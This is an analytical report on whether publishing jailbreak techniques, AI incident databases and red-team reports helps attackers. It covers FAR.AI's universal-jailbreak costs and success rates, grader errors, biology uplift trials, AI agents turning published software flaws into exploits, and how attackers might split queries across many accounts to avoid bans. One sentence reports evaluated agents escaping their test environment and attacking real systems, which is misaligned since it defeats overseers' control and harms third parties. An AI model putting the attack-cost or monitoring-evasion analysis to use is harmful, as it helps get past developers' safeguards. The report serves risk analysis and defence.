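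The average covers large differences between models. The three smaller models gave unsafe responses about 21 percentage points more often under attack, while three of the five larger ones gave them less often than when asked plainly. Maple and colleagues suggest that a model may have recognised the jailbreak and refused, failed to understand the altered request, or replied in a form that the grader could not read. Only the first explanation would mean that the model was well defended. FAR.AI jailbroke one of these three larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and then used it to write many of FAR.AI's harmful test requests, so the model's good result here does not guarantee that it resists attack.

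Models gave unsafe responses 35.7 per cent of the time on average under the most effective category of attack, and 12 per cent under the least effective. Attacks increased the rate of unsafe responses most for the requests that models normally refuse most reliably. The rate rose from 1.56 to 16.67 per cent for requests about violent crime, and from 3.65 to 17.85 per cent for those about weapons of mass harm.

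The MLCommons benchmark tests how well models resist known attacks, not the effect of compiling them. Its 18.65 per cent figure is an average over all the jailbreaks, so it isn't comparable with FAR.AI's 75 per cent threshold, which is a pass mark for individual jailbreaks. The two tests also used different models, requests and definitions of success, so the difference between the figures can't be attributed to combination.

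### The missing control group

The formula also requires results for attackers who have only some of the publications or none, but FAR.AI tested only people who had the whole collection. An equally skilled red-teamer with the same budget but without the collection might have found some of the same weaknesses by trial and error, which would contradict premise 2.

The figures for individual techniques don't show whether combining them has an extra effect, because each figure is an average over whatever else is in the combination. Suppose two techniques are each present in half of all combinations. If each adds five percentage points to the success rate whatever else is present, each has an average benefit of five points. The averages are the same if neither technique does anything alone but together they add ten points. Yet the excess from combining them is zero in the first case and ten points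 in the second.

Timm and colleagues write that jailbreaks often become more effective when attackers combine techniques, so they urge developers to test combinations. This claim probably reflects long experience, and most professional red-teamers would likely agree. It supports premise 1, that the published parts are useful together, but it is expert testimony and doesn't measure how much combining adds. Measuring that would require running every technique alone and then in pairs on the same requests.

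FAR.AI developed a small number of the 67 techniques itself, and a jailbreak that depended on one of these would not show that public material is enough. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that some of the successful jailbreaks used building blocks from public forums and code repositories, which a person could find with about fifteen minutes of searching. "Some" could mean nearly all of them or a handful. FAR.AI could resolve this with data it already has, by counting only the universal jailbreaks made entirely from public techniques. With 385 universal jailbreaks on one model, it would be surprising if none qualified.

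### Automated grading

FAR.AI ran too many tests for people to read every reply, so it used a language model to grade each one on whether it complied, whether it answered the actual question, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand to check the grader. It had wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of harmless replies as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of the actual successes.

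The grader gives so few false alarms that the counts for the weaker models are unlikely to be inflated. A useless jailbreak would get about 2 false passes out of 72, and it needs 54 passes to qualify. Missed successes are a bigger problem. If the grader missed them evenly, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76 per cent on average, barely above the 75 per cent threshold, so many very reliable jailbreaks may have failed to qualify.

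The grader's errors were worst in biology, where it missed a third of the real successes. At that rate, even a perfect biology jailbreak would score about 67 per cent and usually fall short of the threshold for a universal jailbreak. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, and the expert found none for Grok 4.5. Biological safeguards may be much stronger than the others, but the grader's misses could also explain part of this result. The expert had found ten for the older Grok 4.3 using the same grader, so a jailbreak could pass, and the drop to zero probably reflects some real improvement. The size of the biology advantage is uncertain because the estimate of a third comes from only 60 replies, and the misses may have clustered in replies that were only marginally harmful.

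FAR.AI was less careful in its launch post than in its technical report. The post says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested, but the report records no universal jailbreak for that model in biology. Both could be true if the model gave some harmful biology answers without reaching the threshold for a universal jailbreak, but someone who read only the post would get the wrong impression.

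The MLCommons grader made far more mistakes in the other direction, by flagging safe replies as unsafe. When Maple and colleagues compared it with human judgements, it wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of safe replies and missed 16.4 per cent of unsafe ones. These rates can't apply to the whole benchmark. The measured unsafe rate was 18.65 per cent, but it would have been at least 37.9 per cent, even for perfectly safe models, if the grader had flagged that share of all safe replies. The replies that people labelled must have been harder to judge than the typical reply, so nobody can use the error rates to correct the headline figures. Maple and colleagues say that readers shouldn't treat the absolute rates as precise.

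### From a harmful answer to real harm

A reply that satisfies a grader may still be wrong or useless. Timm and colleagues checked whether replies were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or would help anybody cause harm. Earlier research found that jailbreaks could make a model's answers worse, an effect known as the "jailbreak tax". Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't count on it for protection.

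FAR.AI's scoring method creates a separate problem for premise 4, that success gives the attacker a real capability gain. The testers built their checklist of what a harmful answer should contain from the answers of the jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model anyone can download. A reply from Grok or Gemini could therefore pass by covering half of what an attacker could already get from DeepSeek. The stronger models may well have given better answers than the checklist required, but the test didn't measure that.

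The best evidence on the remaining step comes from a laboratory trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial gives an idea of the help people would get after some of a model's safeguards had failed.

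Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). This shows no advantage for AI, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from about 0.25 to 2.6. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, though that estimate is also compatible with no effect. The AI group did tend to get further through the steps of each task, even when its members didn't finish.

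The result surprised people who had followed the models' test scores. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users' belief that the models were helping them declined over the eight weeks.

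The internet group had no AI at all, whereas a real attacker could turn to an open-weight model if a better one refused. For premise 4, this means the gain from jailbreaking a mid-2025 model would be smaller than whatever gain the trial measured. However, the trial may understate the risk because its participants were novices, mostly undergraduates, and someone with more training might have got more out of the same answers.

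Tests of written plans have had different results. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes an experiment in which people had up to two days to draft a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those with unrestricted Claude 4 models scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those with only the internet. Anthropic had found no such benefit in a hands-on test of basic laboratory procedures in 2024. A better plan is of some use to an attacker, who would still have to do the laboratory work.

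People disagree about how much protection that work provides. The usual explanation for the trial's result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, repeating the trial with current models could show a bigger effect. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience was never a reliable defence, because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. However, most participants in the trial failed at the core tasks, which suggests that basic skills are hard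 to acquire in eight weeks without a teacher.

A newer trial makes the comparison that premise 4 calls for. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a test of whether novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with the company's Beam model than with Kimi K3, a model already available. The difference was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was an outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial was too small to support that conclusion because it would probably have missed a moderate benefit. The participants only wrote plans, and Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

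Even a large improvement in laboratory success might not produce an equal increase in harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement about a hypothetical result, but it is consistent with the fact that an attacker also needs materials, time and the intention to kill people.

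Little of this applies to computer crime, where a model's answer may be a working program and the attacker needs no laboratory. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks that got each of the two weaker models to help with cyber attacks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

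## What incident databases and red-team reports reveal about targets

An attacker who has a jailbreak must still choose a system to use it on. Incident databases and red-team reports can help with that choice even when they don't include an attack method, because they name products and describe how those products failed. The more precisely an entry identifies a weakness, the more it helps the attacker.

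### What the databases hold

Under the AI Incident Database's editorial guide, an incident's title should state the harm and, where useful, name the system, its developer or its deployer (the organisation that put it into use). Editors add a date and a description, about 500 characters long, of what happened, how AI was involved, who or what was harmed, and any immediate response. Separate fields list the developer and deployer.

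An attacker would want to know the model and version involved in an earlier failure, the date, the harm, the method, and whether anyone has fixed the problem. An entry that follows the guide gives the date and the harm, and usually names a product or company. It describes the method and any fix in whatever space remains in the paragraph.

The best comparison of the other databases is *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which examined twelve forms for reporting problems, including those of the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, MITRE ATLAS and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID). A published entry may contain less than the form asks for.

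| Database | What people can report | Questions (required) | Kinds of information covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 19 (7) | 9 |
| OECD monitor | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 29 (7) | 21 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 53 (15) | 19 |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 13–19 (6) | 11 |

Most of the twelve forms ask only for the model's name or leave further details to free text. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they also need the version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, since "Claude" can mean several model families, versions and modes, on Anthropic's own website or inside another company's product. An attacker reading the same entry also has trouble telling which system it describes, and a report from last spring may concern a version that nobody can use any more.

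ATLAS comes closest to giving a method, because its case studies describe attacks in stages. AVID has a narrower scope, so its entries should come closer to describing a repeatable weakness than a summary of press coverage would.

### What a reader could learn by joining them

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that incident databases differ so much in structure and detail that combining them across sectors and regions is complicated. But MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* already classifies incidents by type of risk, scores their severity across ten categories of harm, and lets anyone filter them by several fields. It also lists the organisation allegedly involved, so a reader can look up a company and find the harms that people have attributed to its products.

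A list of products ranked by recorded incidents is a poor guide to which one is easiest to break. Suppose one chatbot has 800 million users and 40 recorded incidents, and a rival has 50 million users and 10 incidents. The first chatbot ranks first, but the rival has four times as many incidents per user. Even the rate per user wouldn't measure resistance to jailbreaks, because the databases mix deliberate attacks with accidents and errors, and journalists cover famous companies more closely. An attacker who wants to compare targets would do better with a leaderboard that runs the same test on every model, or by trying the products.

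The deployer's name may be more useful. Anyone can test a public chatbot, but outsiders can't always tell which model a bank or hospital uses behind its own website. If a red-team report describes a weakness in one company's model, and an incident entry shows that a particular bank's customer service runs on that model, someone who reads both can infer that the bank may have the weakness, which neither publication shows alone. The excess risk is probably still small in most cases, because companies often announce their AI suppliers themselves and the attacker would still need a method.

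Sorting incidents might help an attacker, but it also makes the databases useful to everyone else. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) argues that a collection of incidents is only as useful for preventing repeats as the classifications attached to it. Since a typical entry contains little that an attacker could use, removing the company names or the categories would make the databases much less useful to defenders while improving safety very little.

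### A safeguard evaluation by the AI Security Institute

Red-team reports can be much more exact about targets. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which describes an automated attack on two of the best-defended systems open to the public. The institute names the defences as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which use a separate model to check for harmful requests, and the filter that OpenAI applies to requests sent to GPT-5.

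The institute scored answers to questions about biological misuse by checking them for specific technical details. Against Anthropic's system, the attack raised the average score from 0 to 25.5 per cent, and further prompting raised it to 68 per cent. The average against OpenAI's filter was 75.6 per cent. The institute reports that the attacks cost about $330 and $210 to run, and outlines how the attack works. It withholds some details of the algorithm and did not release the attack strings or the code. Both companies saw the results before publication and developed countermeasures.

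A reader therefore learns that both defences failed, for what kind of harm, how badly and how cheaply. The costs are misleading on their own because the institute spent months developing the attack and ran it on accounts protected from bans, unlike an ordinary customer's. The scores also barely support a comparison between the two companies, because the gap shrank from 50 points to about 8 once the testers added the further prompting on Anthropic's side.

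The institute also says that a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. This is evidence on premise 5, that coarser publication delays attackers, because someone with only the public account would presumably need longer. But it is a single case from early 2026, and nobody timed a second researcher who had the code, so we don't know how much delay withholding alone causes. AI coding agents will probably also shorten the delay.

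The AI Security Institute's trends report discloses less and does not name the models. The institute has also announced that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, but the announcement does not describe any of them. This practice informs officials of the trend and gives attackers almost nothing, though a reader who compares several reports can sometimes work out a name or figure that one of them left out.

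### What happens after someone publishes a software flaw

Software security has records of which known flaws attackers use, but nobody has comparable records of what attackers do after reading about a jailbreak. The CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers and briefly describes publicly known software flaws, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of the flaws that attackers have used. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared the dates in the two.

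For flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, so many attacks become known very soon after publication. But CISA listed 24 to 30 per cent of each year's entries on or before the day the record appeared. Most of those attackers must have found the flaw another way, so withholding the record would not have stopped them.

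Security companies disagree about whether attackers are getting faster. Lbath and colleagues report that Mandiant puts the average gap between a patch (a software fix) and the earliest known attack at 63 days for 2018–2019, 5 days for 2023 and an estimated minus 7 days for 2025. VulnCheck finds that the share of flaws exploited by the day of disclosure has stayed flat. Both findings can be true, because a few extreme cases can shift an average. If attackers exploit nine flaws 3 days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the average is minus 7 days, even though most of the attacks came after the patch. A negative average is also weak evidence against publishing, since a patch can't cause an attack that came before it.

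The number of published flaws has changed much more than the speed of attacks. The CVE list gained 89,749 records from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025, and AI tools probably account for part of the rise. Yet the delay before a listed attack did not shorten. Public exploit code appeared a median of 5 days after the record in 2026, up from 1 to 2 days in the previous six years. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may have kept up with the extra flaws, or that attackers may not yet use AI at scale or in ways the catalogues capture.

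Digital Today, a Korean technology news outlet, reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and a flaw in another program, Marimo, after 9 hours and 41 minutes. They may well have worked from the published information, but the timing doesn't prove it. We also can't infer from the timing how many attacks there would have been if the flaws had stayed secret, which the formula for aggregation risk requires.

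### AI agents with and without the public description

Testers can measure how much a public description of a flaw helps an AI agent (a model that can use software tools and work through many steps). They give the agent the same flawed program with and without the description and count how often it succeeds.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the best-known early result, from 2024. An agent based on GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of a set of 15 known flaws, while GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial scanners exploited none. Because the set was so small, each flaw counted for nearly seven percentage points, and the models are now long out of date.

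*CVE-Bench* (2025) tested three agents on flaws in web applications. The best results were 13 per cent without a description of the flaw and 25 per cent with one. One agent did better without a description, because when free to look around it found easier flaws than the ones described. These figures are uncertain, because *CyberEvolver* (2026) gives *CVE-Bench*'s best results as 10 and 12.5 per cent, a difference of one flaw on a benchmark of 40. It also estimates that correcting errors in the benchmark cut the best score with a description from about 57.5 to 12.5 per cent.

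*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a far larger test and gives a firmer answer for older models. It measured whether agents could produce an input that triggers each of 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects, which is a step short of a usable attack. An agent based on GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5 per cent of the flaws when given only the program's code, and on about 9.4 per cent when also given a description of the flaw. The median description is 24 words long and covers details such as the flaw's type, cause and approximate location. Adding a record of the crash and then the patch raised the success rate further.

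*CyberBinGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn a compiled patch into a working attack, found almost no effect in November 2026. It compared the two conditions on the same 50 tasks for each agent.

| Test | Agent | Success without description | Success with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CVE-Bench* | Best of three | 13% | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| *CyberBinGym* | Codex | 24% | 20% |
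| *CyberBinGym* | Kimi | 0% | 2% |

Codex succeeded on 12 tasks without the description and 10 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect is probably small because an agent that can compare the program before and after a fix already has most of what a description would add. In the formula's terms, the patch and the description are closer to two taxonomies that cover the same ground than to an address and its key. The description could still save time and money on a particular task. Kimi took 2.6 hours and $9.39 on one task with the description, and 10.7 hours and $56.30 without it.

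Stronger agents also need less help. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, solved 90 per cent of a version of the CVE-Bench tasks without a description or the source code, so a description could add at most ten percentage points. In *ExploitGym* (2026), where testers gave agents a known flaw to attack, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded with it 157 times and GPT-5.5 did so 120 times. Claude Mythos Preview reached the goal by an unintended route another 69 times and GPT-5.5 another 90 times, so an attacker with such a model might not need the published flaw.

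The same trend makes it harder to withhold anything useful about software, because a published fix reveals the flaw. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 18 public patches for the Firefox browser without the security notices, and it built working exploits for 8 of them. It also built 8 from 21 Windows patches, with the notices. Anthropic was testing its own model, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, also turned published fixes into exploits for six Firefox releases before users had received the updates.

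Success also varies with the kind of flaw. In *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reproduced 82.9 per cent of flaws from their CVE descriptions on one benchmark and 54.3 per cent on another. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025), the rate ranged from 0 to 63 per cent depending on the type of flaw, partly because some programs are hard to set up and log in to.

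Most of these tests give the agent its target. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) made agents find the vulnerable machine on a network that also contained secure ones. Many agents that could exploit a flaw on an isolated machine struggled to tell the machines apart or wasted time on the secure ones. This suggests that knowing where a flaw is can matter as much as knowing how to exploit it. None of the agents got past up-to-date commercial defences, but that result dates from February 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and attacked several real systems, including Hugging Face's.

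### Where the comparison with software fails

A CVE record usually identifies one fault in particular versions of one program. Everybody who runs an affected version has the same fault, and a tester can confirm it with an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one. Most AI incident entries identify a product and a harm. The AI Incident Database recommends 500 characters, or about 80 words, while the median description in the test by Wang and colleagues was 24 words. But a short description of where a fault lies is far more useful to an attacker than a longer one of who was hurt, so the finding that a description more than doubled GPT-4.1's success can't be applied to incident entries.

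A CVE description is more specific than a broad class of attack but less specific than a worked example. A jailbreak taxonomy is usually vaguer than a CVE description, because its categories don't identify a fault in any one model. A red-team report that prints a successful prompt is more specific than a CVE description and resembles ready-made exploit code, since the reader has nothing left to build.

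Fixes also work differently. A software company has to send its patch to customers, which reveals the flaw to anyone who studies the change, and many customers install it late. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26 per cent of known exploited flaws in 2025. A developer that repairs a model on its own servers protects every user at once and need not publish the change, so an attacker sees only that the old prompt has stopped working. A published jailbreak for such a model should therefore lose its value sooner than a published software flaw. Open-weight models are the closest match to unpatched software, because a report that names the exact version and prints the prompt remains accurate for every downloaded copy.

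AI reports may also become more like CVE records. FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, produces reports in a standard machine-readable format and can send one report to many developers and databases at once. If databases published entries with exact versions and steps to reproduce the failure, developers could fix problems faster, and the evidence from software would apply to those entries much more directly. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI keeps no copies by default, and the person reporting decides who receives the report.

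## How query access changes the risk

Someone who reads about a jailbreak learns that it once worked on a particular model. They have to try it on the model to find out whether it still works, and the developer largely controls who can query the model and how often. The same publication can therefore be useless to an attacker who can't query the model, valuable to one who can send only a few queries, and unnecessary to one who can send enough to find jailbreaks without it.

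### Four kinds of attacker

An attacker without query access can read everything published about a model but can't use the model itself. Most people were briefly in this position when GPT-6 Astra came out. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, some organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers got it over the next few days. An attacker without access can practise on other models, but what they learn may not carry over. Timm and colleagues found that some techniques raised success rates on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in every domain, while the effect of others varied by model and domain.

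An attacker with one monitored account has the same access as an ordinary customer. They can test what they have read, but the developer can see the failed attempts and may close the account.

A third kind of attacker has many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, whose answers they wanted for training their own models. An attacker could also use such accounts for jailbreaking. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. It also carried requests from unrelated customers, so a criminal might be able to rent this kind of access.

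The fourth attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it offline. Nobody can ban them or watch what they ask, and only their hardware limits the number of queries. Davies said in his talk that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than models run on their developers' servers. The attacker can also retrain the model. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but further training could undo it.

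Someone working offline can't use the best models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The gap in cyber skills is smaller. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

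### What an attacker learns from replies

A model's reply can show whether an old technique still works, but one failure isn't conclusive, because replies vary by chance. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that sophisticated attackers can still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally good, each would succeed only about 7 per cent of the time, so an attacker who gave up after one failure would usually miss a real weakness.

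An attacker can also use replies to change a technique that has failed. A partial answer suggests that the attempt came closer than one that was flatly refused, which helps the attacker adjust the next one. FAR.AI left these adaptive attacks out of its leaderboard test. Timm and colleagues explain that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks stop making progress, but that each one needs an expensive search against the live model. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, also notes that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore apply to an attacker who works through a list without learning from the replies.

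An attacker who learns from queries may need hundreds of thousands of them. The AI Security Institute's automated search used about 660,000 queries ($330) against Anthropic's classifiers and about 800,000 ($210) against OpenAI's filter.

### Do queries replace publications or add to their value?

One argument is that attackers who can query a model don't need the publications. They can keep trying until something works, so reading only saves them some attempts. In the formula for aggregation risk, free querying raises R(neither), the background risk. If it also leaves R(A and B) roughly unchanged, the publications add less risk. On this view, withholding a taxonomy from people who can query the model all day does little to reduce risk and inconveniences researchers.

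The opposite argument is that query access makes publications more valuable to attackers. Without access, a reader of two hundred papers can't tell which techniques still work. An attacker with access can choose a few candidates from the papers and test them on the model, whereas without the papers there would be too many things to try.

The two arguments apply to different amounts of access. If a fraction p of candidates work, the chance that an attacker finds at least one among n candidates is:

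chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

FAR.AI's results give two values of p for each of the weaker models, one for combinations of techniques chosen at random and one for combinations an expert chose from the same techniques. The expert can represent an attacker who has read a perfect guide to which techniques to use.

| Candidates tested | Grok 4.5, random | Grok 4.5, expert | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random | Gemini 3.1 Pro, expert |
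|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 77.0% | 1.8% | 46.2% |
| 5 | 27.8% | 99.9% | 8.7% | 95.5% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 100% | 30.5% | 100% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 100% | 83.7% | 100% |

The guide has no value without queries. With five candidates, it raises the chance of success by 72 percentage points on Grok and 87 on Gemini. With a hundred, the advantage nearly disappears on Grok but is still 16 points on Gemini. Query access therefore first increases the value of a publication and then reduces it, and the reduction starts later when the model is better defended.

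The random attacker in this table already has FAR.AI's 67 techniques and the software to combine them, so the difference measures only the value of knowing which to pick. Someone without the techniques or software would do worse than the random attacker. The formula also treats every candidate as independent. Many are slight variations on each other and tend to fail together, so real attackers would probably need more attempts than the table shows.

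### The cost of a search

The average cost of finding a working jailbreak is also simple to estimate:

expected cost = cost per candidate ÷ success rate

An attacker searching at random needs about 16 candidates on average on Grok, where the success rate is 6.3 per cent (1 ÷ 0.063), and about 56 on Gemini, where it is 1.8 per cent. At the expert's success rates of 77 and 46 per cent, the averages fall to about 1.3 and 2.2. The number needed in a random search varies widely, and about one attacker in twenty would need more than 46 candidates on Grok, or more than 165 on Gemini.

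For two of the models, none of the 1,000 random candidates succeeded, so the true success rate is below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. An attacker choosing at random would need at least 330 candidates on average, and might be unable to succeed at all.

The expert and random samples differ in size, so their rates can be compared but their raw counts can't. The rates include jailbreaks that work in just one of the five domains, so an attacker who wants help in a particular domain would need more candidates than these averages imply.

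Testing each candidate also takes many queries. Screening 16 candidates with 40 requests each takes 640 queries alone. In Timm and colleagues' cost model, an attacker interested in one domain screens a candidate on eight requests and, if it passes, tests it on about 95 more to make sure it is reliable.

That second step limits how many queries an attacker can save by reading. Suppose, for simplicity, that Grok's rates of 6.3 and 77 per cent applied to a single domain and that every useless candidate failed the first eight requests. A random search would take about 127 queries for screening and 95 for confirmation, or 222 in all. An expert's search would take about 10 and 95, or 105. The expert needs 92 per cent fewer candidates but saves only about half the queries. An attacker who skipped confirmation and used whatever passed the first eight requests would save nearly 92 per cent.

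### FAR.AI's prices

FAR.AI put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, dividing the total spent on each model by the number of jailbreaks found. The totals work out to about $3,650 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, or $3.65 and $5 per candidate. About 6.3 per cent of candidates succeeded against Grok and 1.8 per cent against Gemini.

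Most attackers need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also modelled the cost of finding the first one in a particular domain. In this model, they gave near-duplicates less weight than separate discoveries and required stronger evidence that a jailbreak is reliable.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
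| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the figure is over $14,200 in every domain.

The estimated cost of breaking a model depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average cost of $24 for breaking Grok in the cyber domain. The modelled cost for the same model and domain is $206, more than eight times as much.

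If a universal jailbreak exists, the testers are 95 per cent confident that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. This lower limit doesn't show how much more the attacker would need. It is the same wherever the testers found nothing, so it can't show that Claude Fable 5 resists biological requests better than Grok does. It also depends heavily on the cost model. At Grok's $3.65 per candidate, the simple formula would put the lower limit for biology at only about $1,200.

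The launch post says that the cost of breaking a model varied by over a hundredfold, from $58 to more than $14,000, but this compares an average with a modelled lower limit. When both numbers come from the cost model, the gap is at least 139-fold for Grok in chemistry but only 24-fold for Gemini in cyber. The random counts, which don't include prices, show that the strongest models need at least 21 times as many candidates as Grok and six times as many as Gemini. The expert's results give a bigger gap, because no successes in 500 implies at least 167 candidates, compared with 1.3 for Grok. A hundredfold difference is therefore plausible for Grok but less well supported for Gemini. The ranking is more secure because it stayed the same under every set of assumptions that Timm and colleagues tried.

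In their comparison, an attacker who ran the full reliability test on every candidate would spend $719 to $954 on Grok outside biology and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini. Using quick feedback to drop failures early therefore cuts the cost by a factor of about five to eleven.

None of these prices includes the work of collecting the techniques and turning them into software. FAR.AI assumes that the attacker already has its tools, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that the figures measure difficulty and aren't what anyone would pay on a market. A fuller formula would be:

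total cost = preparation + (cost per candidate ÷ success rate)

If preparation takes $2,000 of somebody's time, breaking Grok costs $2,058 and breaking Gemini $2,278 at the average prices. Most of that is preparation, so a publication that included working code would save an attacker far more than one that ranked the techniques. For a model that takes thousands of dollars of queries to break, the ranking could save more than the code.

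Such a ranking is of limited value, though, to an attacker with unrestricted access. FAR.AI's comparison of techniques came from the random tests, which cost about $3,650 on Grok. An attacker with the same software could learn much the same for a similar sum, so a published ranking would save them no more than that. The ranking would be worth much more to an attacker whose account the developer would close long before they had tested a thousand candidates.

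### Rate limits, bans and monitoring

Rate limits are most effective against attackers who rely on queries alone. If a company allowed each customer 1,000 queries a day, an attacker with one account would need 660 days to make the 660,000 queries in the AI Security Institute's test. Screening 16 random combinations of published techniques on Grok would take less than a day, and screening 56 on Gemini would take three days. A limit low enough to hinder an attacker who has read the literature would also restrict many honest customers.

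Account bans make each failure more expensive. If an attacker loses two accounts for every candidate they test and pays $5 to replace each one, a candidate on Grok costs $13.65 instead of $3.65. The average cost of a random search rises from $58 to about $217, and the expert's rises from about $5 to $18, so expert knowledge now saves $199 instead of $53. In general, the harder a developer makes trial and error, the more an attacker gains from a publication that reduces the errors.

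Access controls are not a substitute for care in publishing. Good controls reduce the total risk because fewer attackers succeed, but those who do are more likely to have relied on published material. With weak controls, more attackers succeed and they are less likely to have relied on it. A company that lets people query its model freely therefore isn't in a strong position to blame researchers for publishing what attackers could easily have found out themselves.

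Bans also depend on the provider noticing the attempts. The AI Security Institute, whose own accounts were exempt, acknowledges that repeated warnings on standard accounts would probably have led to a ban. An attacker can spread the warnings across many accounts. If 660,000 queries are divided among 20,000 accounts, each account sends only 33, which a system that examines accounts one at a time might not flag.

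For this reason the institute recommends monitoring traffic as a whole for suspicious patterns. Anthropic says it has built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, and its experience suggests they can work. The accounts in DeepSeek's campaign shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic identified MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. But those campaigns involved between 150,000 and 13 million exchanges. Monitoring is less likely to catch a reader who already knows what to look for than someone who has to search, because a reader who needs only two candidates and a hundred queries leaves a much fainter pattern.

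### Identity checks and restricted release

Identity checks make bans harder to escape, because a person can't replace their identity as easily as an email address. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. The extra checks also burden honest students and researchers.

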